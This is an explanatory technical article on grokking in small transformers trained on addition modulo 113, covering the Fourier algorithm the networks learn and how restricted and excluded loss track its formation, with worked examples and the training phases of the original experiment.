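# Tracking circuit formation during grokking with mechanistic progress measures

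## Grokking and the algorithm a small transformer learns for modular addition

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early, performs no better than chance on unseen inputs for a long time afterwards, and then generalizes. Most experiments on grokking use very small networks and arithmetic puzzles, because one graphics processor is enough to train such a network and the full set of possible inputs is small enough to check. For one of these puzzles, addition modulo a prime number, researchers have also worked out which algorithm the trained network uses. They can therefore measure how much of the algorithm each saved copy of the network contained, including copies from well before the test score changed. Researchers call this kind of quantity a progress measure, and a mechanistic progress measure when it derives from a reverse-engineered account of the network. Such accounts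 come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a question with a fixed list of possible answers, it outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over examples. It is zero when the network always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and about 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) when it guesses uniformly among 113 answers. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit.

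Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to lower the loss on a training set. Researchers hold back other examples, as a test or validation set, to see whether the network generalizes. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so large weights persist only where they keep lowering the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Ablation means removing or replacing a component of a network to see whether its performance depends on that component.

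### The first reports

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, after first presenting the work at a 2021 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations on two numbers. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so it could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

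Their best-known run used division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round when they reach the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Half of the table went into the training set. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalization until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000, roughly a thousand times later than training accuracy did. The long flat stretch between the two rises is the plateau. Validation loss got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell for a second time.

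The length of the plateau depends heavily on the amount of data. For the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when 25 to 30% of the table was in the training set, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose together, so grokking did not occur. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the training budget even with 95% of the table. Weight decay helped most among the interventions they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others, although the division run used none.

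Grokking is most dramatic in arithmetic, but it also occurs in other tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported it on handwritten digits, film reviews and a dataset of molecules, though in a weaker form and with a slightly non-standard set-up.

Power and colleagues also reported a clue to how the networks worked. When they projected the output weights of a network trained on modular addition onto a plane, the numbers formed a circular arrangement, and repeatedly adding 8 traced out a kind of number line.

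### The 2023 experiment

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, simplifying the network until they could interpret it completely. The task is to output c = a + b modulo P, with P = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. A random 30% of these, about 3,800, formed the training set, and all the remaining pairs formed the test set.

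The input has three positions: a, b and an equals sign, where the network produces its answer. An embedding table turns each number into a vector of 128 values. One attention layer with four heads, each of dimension 32, then moves information from a and b to the equals sign. Next is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative (ReLU). Two final matrices convert the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers, and this makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

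Training ran for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each update used the whole training set, so one epoch, or pass through the training data, was one step. The network soon reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. The same happened across five runs with different random starting weights.

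The networks grokked when trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalized immediately, and with 10 or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. They also did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, meaning any pressure in training towards simpler solutions. This seems to conflict with the division run of Power and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the "slingshot" mechanism, an instability that adaptive optimizers can produce, acts as a hidden regularizer in runs without weight decay.

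### Addition on a circle

Adding a and b modulo 113 is like turning the hand of a dial with 113 marks by a marks from the top and then by b more, because full turns cancel. The trained network does the same with angles, using several dials at once. On each dial, adding 1 turns the hand by a different angle, w_k = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. A number a then corresponds to the angle w_k·a, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication.

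In the first step, the embedding table maps a to cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b to cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), for a few values of k. A lookup table can do this because there are only 113 possible inputs.

**Step 2, combining.** The attention layer and the MLP compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w_k(a+b), through the addition formulas of trigonometry. With x for the angle that belongs to a, and y for the angle that belongs to b, the formulas are:

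cos(x+y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x+y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The right-hand sides contain products of a function of a and a function of b, which a purely linear layer cannot compute. Attention can approximate these products because it multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that depend on a and b. In the main network, two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency. The other two mostly amplify the sines and cosines from the embedding. The neurons add further nonlinearity, and most respond to products of waves at only one frequency.

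**Step 3, reading off.** For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

No new products of unknowns arise at this point. For a given logit c is fixed, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the weights can store, and the operation is linear. The output matrices also add up the results for the different frequencies, so that

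logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where the α_k are positive coefficients. These five values of k are the key frequencies of the main network.

If a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. For c = 37, the difference a+b−c is 113, so every angle in the formula is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. No other c makes all the cosines equal 1, so 37 gets the highest logit.

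In principle one frequency would be enough, since a single cosine peaks only at the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. For example, c = 45 is 8 away from the right answer, 37. At frequency 14, a distance of 8 amounts to 14 × 8 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn, one short of a full circle, and the cosine is 0.998. At frequency 35, the same distance amounts to nearly half a turn, and the cosine is −0.990. Adding the two waves removes the false peak at 8 but leaves one at 16, where both are close to 1. Adding frequency 52 lowers that peak. The values below are calculated from the formula, with the five frequencies weighted equally.

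| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

(Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for frequency 52 at distance 16; the formula gives −0.65. Their point stands either way.)

The size of the gap matters because softmax depends on differences between logits. A network using only frequency 14 would have to multiply the cosine by roughly ten thousand to match the real network's test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Logits that large need large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Combining a few frequencies produces a wide gap with modest logits.

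### Evidence that the network works this way

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies, so it offers an easy way to check the claim about sines and cosines. Modulo 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k are mirror images. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding table and found appreciable weight at only six of them. The later layers make significant use of five of those six, called the key frequencies. The matrix that maps neuron outputs to logits is just as sparse. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its norm.

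In their broadest check, Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits for every input pair and candidate answer, 113³ or about 1.44 million in all, with the five-term sum above. They adjusted only the five coefficients α_k, and the fit explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the network's logits with the fitted formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% of the variance that the formula misses was slightly harming performance.

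A good fit doesn't show that the network uses the pattern in its computation, so Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Removing only the ten directions from the neurons' outputs raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In the preprint monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) says that strong evidence for a circuit shows that ablating it destroys the behaviour, restoring it brings the behaviour back, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the result carries over to new examples. The modular addition work meets the ablation and replacement tests unusually well. Carrying over to new examples is hardly an issue because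 there are only 12,769 possible inputs.

The account also extends to other networks, with some exceptions. Networks trained from four other random seeds learned the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from seed to seed; one run used 40, 44 and 53. Tracking the algorithm during training therefore requires first identifying the frequencies that a particular run uses. For networks trained with weight decay on other data fractions, with other primes or with two layers, the sum of cosines in most cases explained between 84 and 99% of the variance in the logits, though it explained only 64% for one network trained on 80% of the pairs. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also generalized, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

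### Progress that the accuracy curve misses

Accuracy stays flat for thousands of epochs during the plateau, and there are two possible explanations. Training might move among solutions that fit the training data until it happens to reach one that generalizes, a view that Nanda and colleagues trace to a 2022 post by Beren Millidge. Or it might be building the general solution throughout the plateau without yet changing the model's answers.

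In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had tested this choice on a different problem. The input is a string of random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at a few hidden positions. A guess that names all but one of the positions correctly is as uncorrelated with the label as a guess that names none. Networks of many designs still solved the problem, nearly always after a long stretch without visible progress and then a rapid fall in error.

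Barak and colleagues found evidence that training is not a blind search. A blind search would be most likely to succeed at the start, so some runs should finish almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Its duration would also depend on the random order of the data, whereas in the experiments it depended mostly on the initial weights, and runs from the same starting point finished at similar times. Barak and colleagues also proved that a simplified network's error stays at 49% or above, where guessing gives 50%, for nearly all of the time to convergence, even though the process is deterministic and moves steadily towards the solution throughout.

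They concluded that there must be progress measures, which they defined as scalar quantities that depend on the state of training, such as the current weights, and predict the time to success. One measure they plotted, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, grows gradually through the flat stretch. Their theory explains this growth using a property of the gradient specific to this problem.

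Nanda and colleagues want a metric that precedes the sudden change, varies more smoothly, and is causally linked to it. The causal link is harder to establish than the other two, because a quantity can rise early and smoothly for unrelated reasons.

Part of the suddenness comes from accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest logit. Suppose the correct logit climbs steadily during training, from 3 below the highest incorrect logit to 3 above it. Accuracy on that input is 0 for the first half of the climb and 1 for the second. Average accuracy rises gradually if inputs cross this threshold at different times, and jumps if they cross together. The Fourier algorithm favours crossing together because its logits depend only on a+b−c, so the correct answer's lead is the same for every pair of inputs. The remains of memorization disturb this symmetry but do not remove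 it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the general version of this argument in 2023 about large language models, some of whose abilities had seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. Tasks that require an exact match over several words make improvement look even more abrupt. If a model's chance of getting each of five words right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the words are independent, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%.

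Others dispute how widely the argument applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. Both measures still changed abruptly, as accuracy did, once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for counting an ability as emergent, because scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% at four increasing sizes would fall short of it, although most readers would call the last step a jump.

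Using a continuous metric does not by itself remove the plateau in grokking. Test loss is continuous, but in Power and colleagues' division run it rose for most of the plateau before it began to fall. In the modular addition network, it stayed high and then fell suddenly. Test loss measures the network's whole output, which during the plateau combines what the network has memorized with whatever part of the algorithm it has already learned. Nanda and colleagues separated the two with restricted loss, computed on the key frequencies alone, and excluded loss, computed on the training data with those frequencies removed.

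## How restricted loss and excluded loss are computed

At each saved checkpoint, researchers split the model's logits into two parts. One part consists of waves in a + b at the key frequencies, which is the form the known algorithm produces, and the other is everything else. Restricted loss is the loss when everything but the waves is ablated, and excluded loss is the loss when only the waves are ablated.

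### From a checkpoint to two numbers

The calculation starts from the checkpoints of a finished training run. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* offers 400 checkpoints of a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, one for every 100 epochs, so anyone can obtain them without training a network.

1. Find the key frequencies in the final network. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a table with one row for each of the 113 answers and one column for each of the 512 neurons, whose entries are the weights with which each neuron raises or lowers each answer. A Fourier transform down the rows yields, for every frequency, a cosine vector and a sine vector of 512 numbers. As *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the experiment, explains, these vectors are tiny at most frequencies. The few frequencies with large vectors are the key ones.

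2. Run the checkpoint on all 113 × 113 pairs and record the logits at the equals sign. Each candidate answer c now has its own 113 × 113 grid of logits, L_c(a, b).

3. Measure how much of each wave every grid contains. For each key frequency k, with w_k = 2πk/113 as before:

A_k,c = (2/113²) · Σ_a,b L_c(a, b) · cos(w_k(a+b))

B_k,c = (2/113²) · Σ_a,b L_c(a, b) · sin(w_k(a+b))

4. Rebuild the logits with the waves alone, or subtract the waves from the original. With M_c for the average of L_c over all pairs, the two results are:

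restricted logit = M_c + Σ_k [A_k,c · cos(w_k(a+b)) + B_k,c · sin(w_k(a+b))]

excluded logit = L_c(a, b) − Σ_k [A_k,c · cos(w_k(a+b)) + B_k,c · sin(w_k(a+b))]

5. Compute the loss from the new logits.

Steps 3 and 4 are a two-dimensional Fourier transform and its inverse, limited to the relevant terms. The notebook that Nanda and colleagues released does not call a ready-made transform either, according to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*. It writes each two-dimensional wave as the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, and projects onto it.

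Step 5 is sensitive to rounding error. In single precision, a logit near 20 has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻⁶, which is larger than the finished network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Public code for the experiment therefore computes the loss with a high-precision function.

### Ten terms, twenty or forty

Nanda and colleagues define restricted loss by keeping the constant and "the 20 terms corresponding to" the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) in the logits, but they describe keeping 40 components when they test the finished network.

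At each frequency w_k, a grid over a and b can contain eight patterns besides the constant. Four of them vary with only one input: cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). The other four are products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Five key frequencies therefore give 40 patterns, 20 of which are products. The functions of a + b span only ten directions, because cos(w_k(a+b)) is a fixed combination of two products and sin(w_k(a+b)) is a fixed combination of the other two. The remaining ten combinations of products are waves in a − b, which the addition algorithm does not use.

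Balcells (2024) published a working notebook, *Grokking Modular Addition*, based on the interpretability course ARENA, and credits most of the code for the training analysis to Nanda. Its function for restricted loss, called trig loss, keeps ten directions, two per frequency, and adds the average logits back. Its function for excluded loss subtracts the same ten directions. The formulas above follow this version, which is probably close to what produced the published curves, though the paper's wording would also fit a version that keeps all 20 products separately.

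Restricted loss depends heavily on which terms are kept. Nanda and colleagues kept 40 components, which lowered the finished network's test loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Balcells's notebook kept ten directions, which lowered the loss by more than 99%, from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The starting values differ partly because the notebook averages over all pairs, not just the test set. Both appear to use the same network, since they find the same five key frequencies and the same 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14. Restricted losses from two implementations are therefore comparable only if both keep the same terms.

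### Which pairs enter the loss

Excluded loss uses the training pairs alone. On unseen pairs a memorizing circuit gives no useful answer, so removing the Fourier part would leave a loss at or above chance in every network, whether it had memorized or generalized. On training pairs the two cases separate. If a network still gets the training pairs right without its key frequencies, it must be using something else, and the only other thing available to it is memory. (Balcells's text describes excluded loss as covering the entire dataset, but the function in the notebook evaluates it on the training pairs.)

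Restricted loss is nearly the same whether it is computed on the training pairs or on all pairs. With ten directions, the restricted logits depend on a and b only through their sum, so all pairs with the same sum have the same loss. A random 30% of the pairs contains every sum about equally often, so the two curves would coincide for any network, including one that had only memorized. Balcells got identical curves and took them as a sign that only the general solution uses the wave terms, which does not follow.

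### A lookup table and a Fourier solution, worked by hand

Nanda and colleagues base excluded loss on the premise that a memorizing solution "should be spread out in the Fourier domain", so deleting a few directions barely affects it. The figures below check this for two idealized networks. They are calculated by hand from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

The lookup table stores only the answers to its training pairs, which are 30% of all pairs. On a training pair, the correct answer has a logit of 20 and every other answer has a logit of 0. On an unseen pair, every logit is 0. So its training loss is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and its test loss is ln 113, or 4.73.

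To find its restricted loss, take the grid for one answer c. It is zero except on the 113 pairs that add up to c, and on about 30% of those it is 20. The average over these 113 pairs is therefore 6. Waves in a + b cannot tell apart two pairs with the same sum, so the projection depends only on such averages: 6 where the sum equals c, and 0 for every other sum. A single spike of this kind contains all frequencies in equal amounts:

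spike of height 6 = (6/113) · [1 + 2 · Σ_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))], with k running from 1 to 56

Each frequency has a coefficient of 12/113, or 0.106. When only the five key frequencies remain, the correct answer's logit is 5 × 0.106 = 0.53 above the average logit, and the restricted loss is 4.21. Computing excluded loss subtracts the same 0.53 from the correct logit of 20, which raises the training loss from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, still practically zero.

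The Fourier solution has logits of 4 · Σ_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five key frequencies, so the correct answer also has a logit of 20. Its loss is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ on every pair. Restricting the logits to the key frequencies removes nothing, so the loss is unchanged. Excluding those frequencies sets every logit to 0 and raises the loss to 4.73.

Mixtures of the two, made by adding their logits, fall in between. The last row changes one assumption, so that the memorizing part also produces guesses on unseen pairs. For each unseen pair, it gives one randomly chosen wrong answer a logit of 10, the same logit it gives the right answer on a training pair.

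| Correct logit from the table + from the Fourier solution | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 | 4.21 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 + 5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.03 | 0.86 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 + 10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.0067 |
| 5 + 15 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 20 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.73 |
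| 10 + 10, wrong guesses on unseen pairs | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.44 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

The memorized table spreads evenly over the 56 frequencies, with 0.106 in each, but not over all 12,769 patterns in a grid, so the premise about memorization is only half right. The ten key directions hold 2.7% of the table's squared logits, compared with 0.08% under an even spread. The excess arises because the memorized answers are correct and so lie along the lines where a + b = c, which gives the table some of the structure of addition.

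This leak is small here, but its size depends on the set-up. With five key frequencies, the correct answer's advantage is its logit times the fraction of pairs in the training set times 10/113. A table that covered 80% of the pairs would have an advantage of 1.4 instead of 0.53. A restricted loss slightly below 4.73 is therefore not evidence that the Fourier circuit has begun to form. For a network trained on 30% of the pairs with logits of this size, a better baseline is about 4.2.

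Excluded loss also rises very unevenly. When half of the correct logit comes from the Fourier solution, excluded loss is only 0.0067, because a memorized logit of 10 is large enough to outweigh 112 incorrect logits of 0. It climbs steeply only once the memorized logit nears ln 112, about 4.7. A plot of excluded loss on a linear scale would look almost flat during the first half of the changeover, while the logarithmic scale that Balcells uses shows a rise by a factor of more than ten thousand.

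In the first five rows, restricted loss gives little information beyond test loss, because the ideal table outputs nothing for unseen pairs and so leaves the Fourier solution there unchanged. In the last row, which is closer to a real network, half of the answers on unseen pairs are wrong and test loss is 1.44, but restricted loss stays at 0.06. The wrong guesses follow no pattern in a + b, so they almost cancel in the averages of step 3. This is why restricted loss can fall while test loss is still high.

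Restricted loss is also confounded by the scale of the logits. If every logit in the Fourier part is multiplied by four, so that the correct logit rises from 5 to 20, the loss falls from 1.03 to 0.0003, even though the algorithm is equally complete and every answer equally correct. A blog post, *Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition*, describes scores built from the phases of the Fourier coefficients, which are intended to be less sensitive to pure growth in scale, and compares them with test accuracy. The post is one person's exploratory work, but the problem affects every measure that passes logits through softmax.

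### Companion measures

Several related quantities avoid one weakness or another of the two losses. The simplest is the size of each cosine wave in the logits. Nanda and colleagues regressed the logits of every checkpoint on the five waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)). Over the complete set of inputs and answers the waves are uncorrelated, so the regression reduces to a projection:

α_k = (2/113³) · Σ_a,b,c L_c(a, b) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

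For the lookup table, α_k is 0.106 at all 56 frequencies. For the Fourier solution, it is 4 at the five key frequencies and 0 elsewhere. These coefficients have the same units as the logits, so they grow in proportion to the circuit's strength and do not saturate as a loss does.

Balcells's notebook also tracks the share of the logits' variance in the ten key directions. This share does not change when all logits grow together, and it is 2.7% for the lookup table and almost 100% for the finished network. By the same calculation, the key directions account for only 10 to 20% of the variance in the MLP neurons' activations at the end of training. The neurons also carry waves in a alone and in b alone, which the output matrices filter out.

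The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how concentrated a matrix is on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the norms of the Fourier components of the embedding matrix and of the neuron-to-logit matrix. With n norms sorted from the smallest, x_1, to the largest, x_n, and S for their sum, it is:

G = 1 − 2 · Σ_i (x_i / S) · (n − i + ½) / n

If all norms are equal, G is 0. If m of the n norms are equal and the rest are zero, G is 1 − m/n, so five frequencies out of 56 would give 0.91. Real networks come fairly close to such values. A one-layer network with three key frequencies, trained on 70% of the pairs, reached 0.80 for the embedding and 0.91 for the neuron-to-logit matrix. The networks trained with dropout, which generalized without a sparse embedding, reached only about 0.19 to 0.26 for the embedding. The Gini coefficient can be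 computed from the weights alone, without a list of key frequencies or model outputs, but it relies on the solution being sparse in Fourier terms.

Sparsity of this kind may also help a network generalize. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report that penalizing the absolute size of the Fourier components of the embedding and unembedding layers bypasses grokking and trains the models up to three times faster. The basis of the penalty seems to matter, because when Nanda and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the ordinary weights instead, none of their networks grokked. They speculate that such a penalty favours sparsity across neurons at the expense of sparsity across frequencies.

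The sum of squared weights, Σ w² over all parameters, is the least specific of the accompanying measures because it does not identify which algorithm a network uses. Weight decay pushes this sum down, so tracking it helps relate the other curves to that pressure during training.

Excluded loss can also be computed for a single frequency by removing one key frequency and keeping the other four. This raises the loss far less than removing all five. When Balcells removed the neurons tuned to one frequency at a time from the finished network, the loss rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0002 without frequency 14 and to 0.024 without frequency 52, so it stayed small despite the large relative increases. The ideal Fourier solution behaves similarly. Its loss rises to about 0.09 without frequency 52, which suppresses the false peak at distance 16.

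In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention another variant, which computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. This variant doesn't require knowing the key frequencies beforehand. They report that its curves look broadly similar to those of the ordinary version, though they do not show them. But its values are on a different scale. For the ideal Fourier solution, it reaches at most about 0.09, compared with 4.73 when all five frequencies are removed, because the four remaining waves are still enough to identify the right answer on almost every pair.

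### What the ablations do to finished networks

Before using an ablation to follow training, it makes sense to test it on a network that has certainly learned the algorithm, to see whether the ablation separates the algorithm from everything else in the network. Nanda and colleagues repeated the ablations on the four networks trained from other random seeds.

| Seed | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | All other frequencies removed |
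|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 to 75% in each case, in line with the main run. This justifies treating restricted loss as the loss of the circuit.

The loss in the middle column is worse than chance, whereas the ideal Fourier solution gives exactly the chance loss of 4.73. In the ideal case, nothing remains after the subtraction. In a real network, the subtraction leaves irregular leftovers that make some wrong answers score higher than the right one. Random leftovers with a standard deviation of about 2 across the answers would be enough to raise the loss from 4.73 to 6.5. An excluded loss above 4.73 is therefore not an error, and it does not indicate more reliance on the circuit than a loss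 of 4.73 would.

### Hindsight and held-out outputs

Both losses depend on key frequencies identified from the final network, which is the most serious objection to using either as an early signal. At epoch 2,000, nobody can know which five frequencies this run will end with. Balcells found that two of the five were visible as small peaks in the embedding after only 200 epochs, but a researcher looking only at that checkpoint would have had no reason to choose them over other small peaks. All five were visible after about 7,000 epochs.

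The selection may also make the curves look better than they should. Every frequency on the list was large at the end of training, so it must have grown at some point, and any frequency that grew and then died out is missing. If a checkpoint computed some sums correctly with frequencies that the network later stopped using, restricted loss would not reflect that ability. Excluded loss would leave those frequencies in place, so their contribution would be mistaken for memorization. The main network is a mild example, since its embedding has appreciable weight at a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use. The list also depends on judgement, because Nanda and colleagues take the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" and give no numerical cutoff. The choice is easy when three or four frequencies stand far above the others and harder in the dropout networks, for which they list between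 five and nine.

Taking the maximum over 56 frequencies answers the part of the objection about the choice of frequencies. It still requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves in a + b, which was learned by reverse-engineering a trained network. Once one network is understood, the variant can track another as it trains from a new seed, even though the new network's frequencies are unknown.

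The other limit is that neither measure can be computed from the training data alone. Steps 2 and 3 use the logits on all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% that the network never trained on. Excluded loss covers the training pairs, but the waves it subtracts come from averages over the whole grid.

The held-out outputs distinguish memorization from the general algorithm, because the two can look identical on the training pairs. There, the lookup table outputs 20 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer, and a perfect general solution could do the same. If step 3 averaged over only the training pairs, the average on the correct sums would be 20 instead of 6. The leak into the five key frequencies would grow from 0.53 to 1.77, and the restricted loss of a network that had only memorized would drop from 4.21 to about 3.1. Excluded loss would also be distorted, because the subtraction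 would remove more of the memorized answers.

For addition modulo 113, one pass through a small network covers the complete grid of input pairs. Five-digit addition, which Nanda and colleagues also studied, has 10¹⁰ pairs, so computing a version of either loss for that task would require estimating its averages from a sample that includes unseen inputs.

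## Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup in the original experiment

Nanda and colleagues computed restricted loss, excluded loss and the companion measures at checkpoints throughout their main run. The curves bend at about the same epochs, which the researchers used to divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Little changes after about epoch 14,000.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
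|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | rises | flat and high | falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Gini coefficients | nearly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |

### The main run, phase by phase

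In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorizes its training pairs. Training loss drops sharply and excluded loss falls with it, so the network is fitting those pairs without the frequencies it later depends on. Restricted loss stays high because those frequencies contribute almost nothing to its predictions yet. The weights grow because larger weights produce larger logits, which lower training loss.

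Test loss meanwhile rises well above 4.73, the loss of uniform guessing. Neel Nanda explained why in a February 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. To score 4.73 on an unfamiliar pair, a network has to learn to give every answer the same probability. Training doesn't teach this, because the network fits every training pair and nothing penalizes confident answers on other pairs.

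Circuit formation lasts 8,000 epochs, a fifth of the run. Training and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises smoothly and restricted loss begins to fall. The coefficients of the five cosine waves in the logits also grow smoothly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network shifts gradually from the memorizing circuit to the Fourier circuit while its answers on the training pairs remain correct.

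The weights shrink during this phase, at first mostly in the MLP. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first reported this run in a post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, where they interpret the early drop as a sign that weight decay has begun to matter. When a network multiplies matrices in sequence, doubling one and halving the next leaves the product unchanged, and the sum of squared weights is smallest when the matrices' norms are equal. During memorization the MLP's matrices had grown larger than the rest, so weight decay was too weak to even them out. Between about epochs 1,000 and 3,000 they shrank to the level of the others. Nanda and Lieberum take this as suggestive evidence that most of the memorization was in the MLP.

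Cleanup begins at about epoch 9,400. Test loss falls sharply and test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The sum of squared weights also falls sharply, the embedding and the neuron-to-logit matrix quickly become sparser in the Fourier basis, and excluded loss levels off. By this point the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit, so weight decay can remove the memorizing weights without raising training loss much.

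Nanda trained the network for 50,000 epochs. The curves were stable from epoch 14,000 until around epoch 43,000, when training loss and restricted loss fell a little further while test loss rose. The attention heads also began to attend to the equals sign, which they had not done before. Nanda and Lieberum did not investigate this change, and their published analysis stops before it.

### A correct signal under the residue of memorization

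The sharp fall in test loss that gives grokking its name happens during cleanup. The network has a working version of the algorithm some time before this, but the memorizing circuit's output outweighs the algorithm's on unseen pairs.

The unseen pair 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the Fourier circuit has the ideal form described earlier, with five equally weighted frequencies. The memorizing circuit has no stored answer for this pair, so its output is arbitrary. Suppose that it gives its highest logit to 39, for which the Fourier circuit's logit is almost 0. The network's logits are the sum of the two circuits' logits. The sizes below are invented to resemble the phases, and the losses are calculated from them.

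| Moment | Fourier circuit's logit for 37 | Memorizing circuit's logit for 39 | Top answer | Loss on this pair | Loss with the memorizing part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of memorization | 0 | 20 | 39 | 20.0 | 4.73 |
| Middle of circuit formation | 5 | 18 | 39 | 13.0 | 1.03 |
| End of circuit formation | 10 | 16 | 39 | 5.9 | 0.072 |
| During cleanup | 10 | 4 | 37 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| After cleanup | 20 | 0 | 37 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

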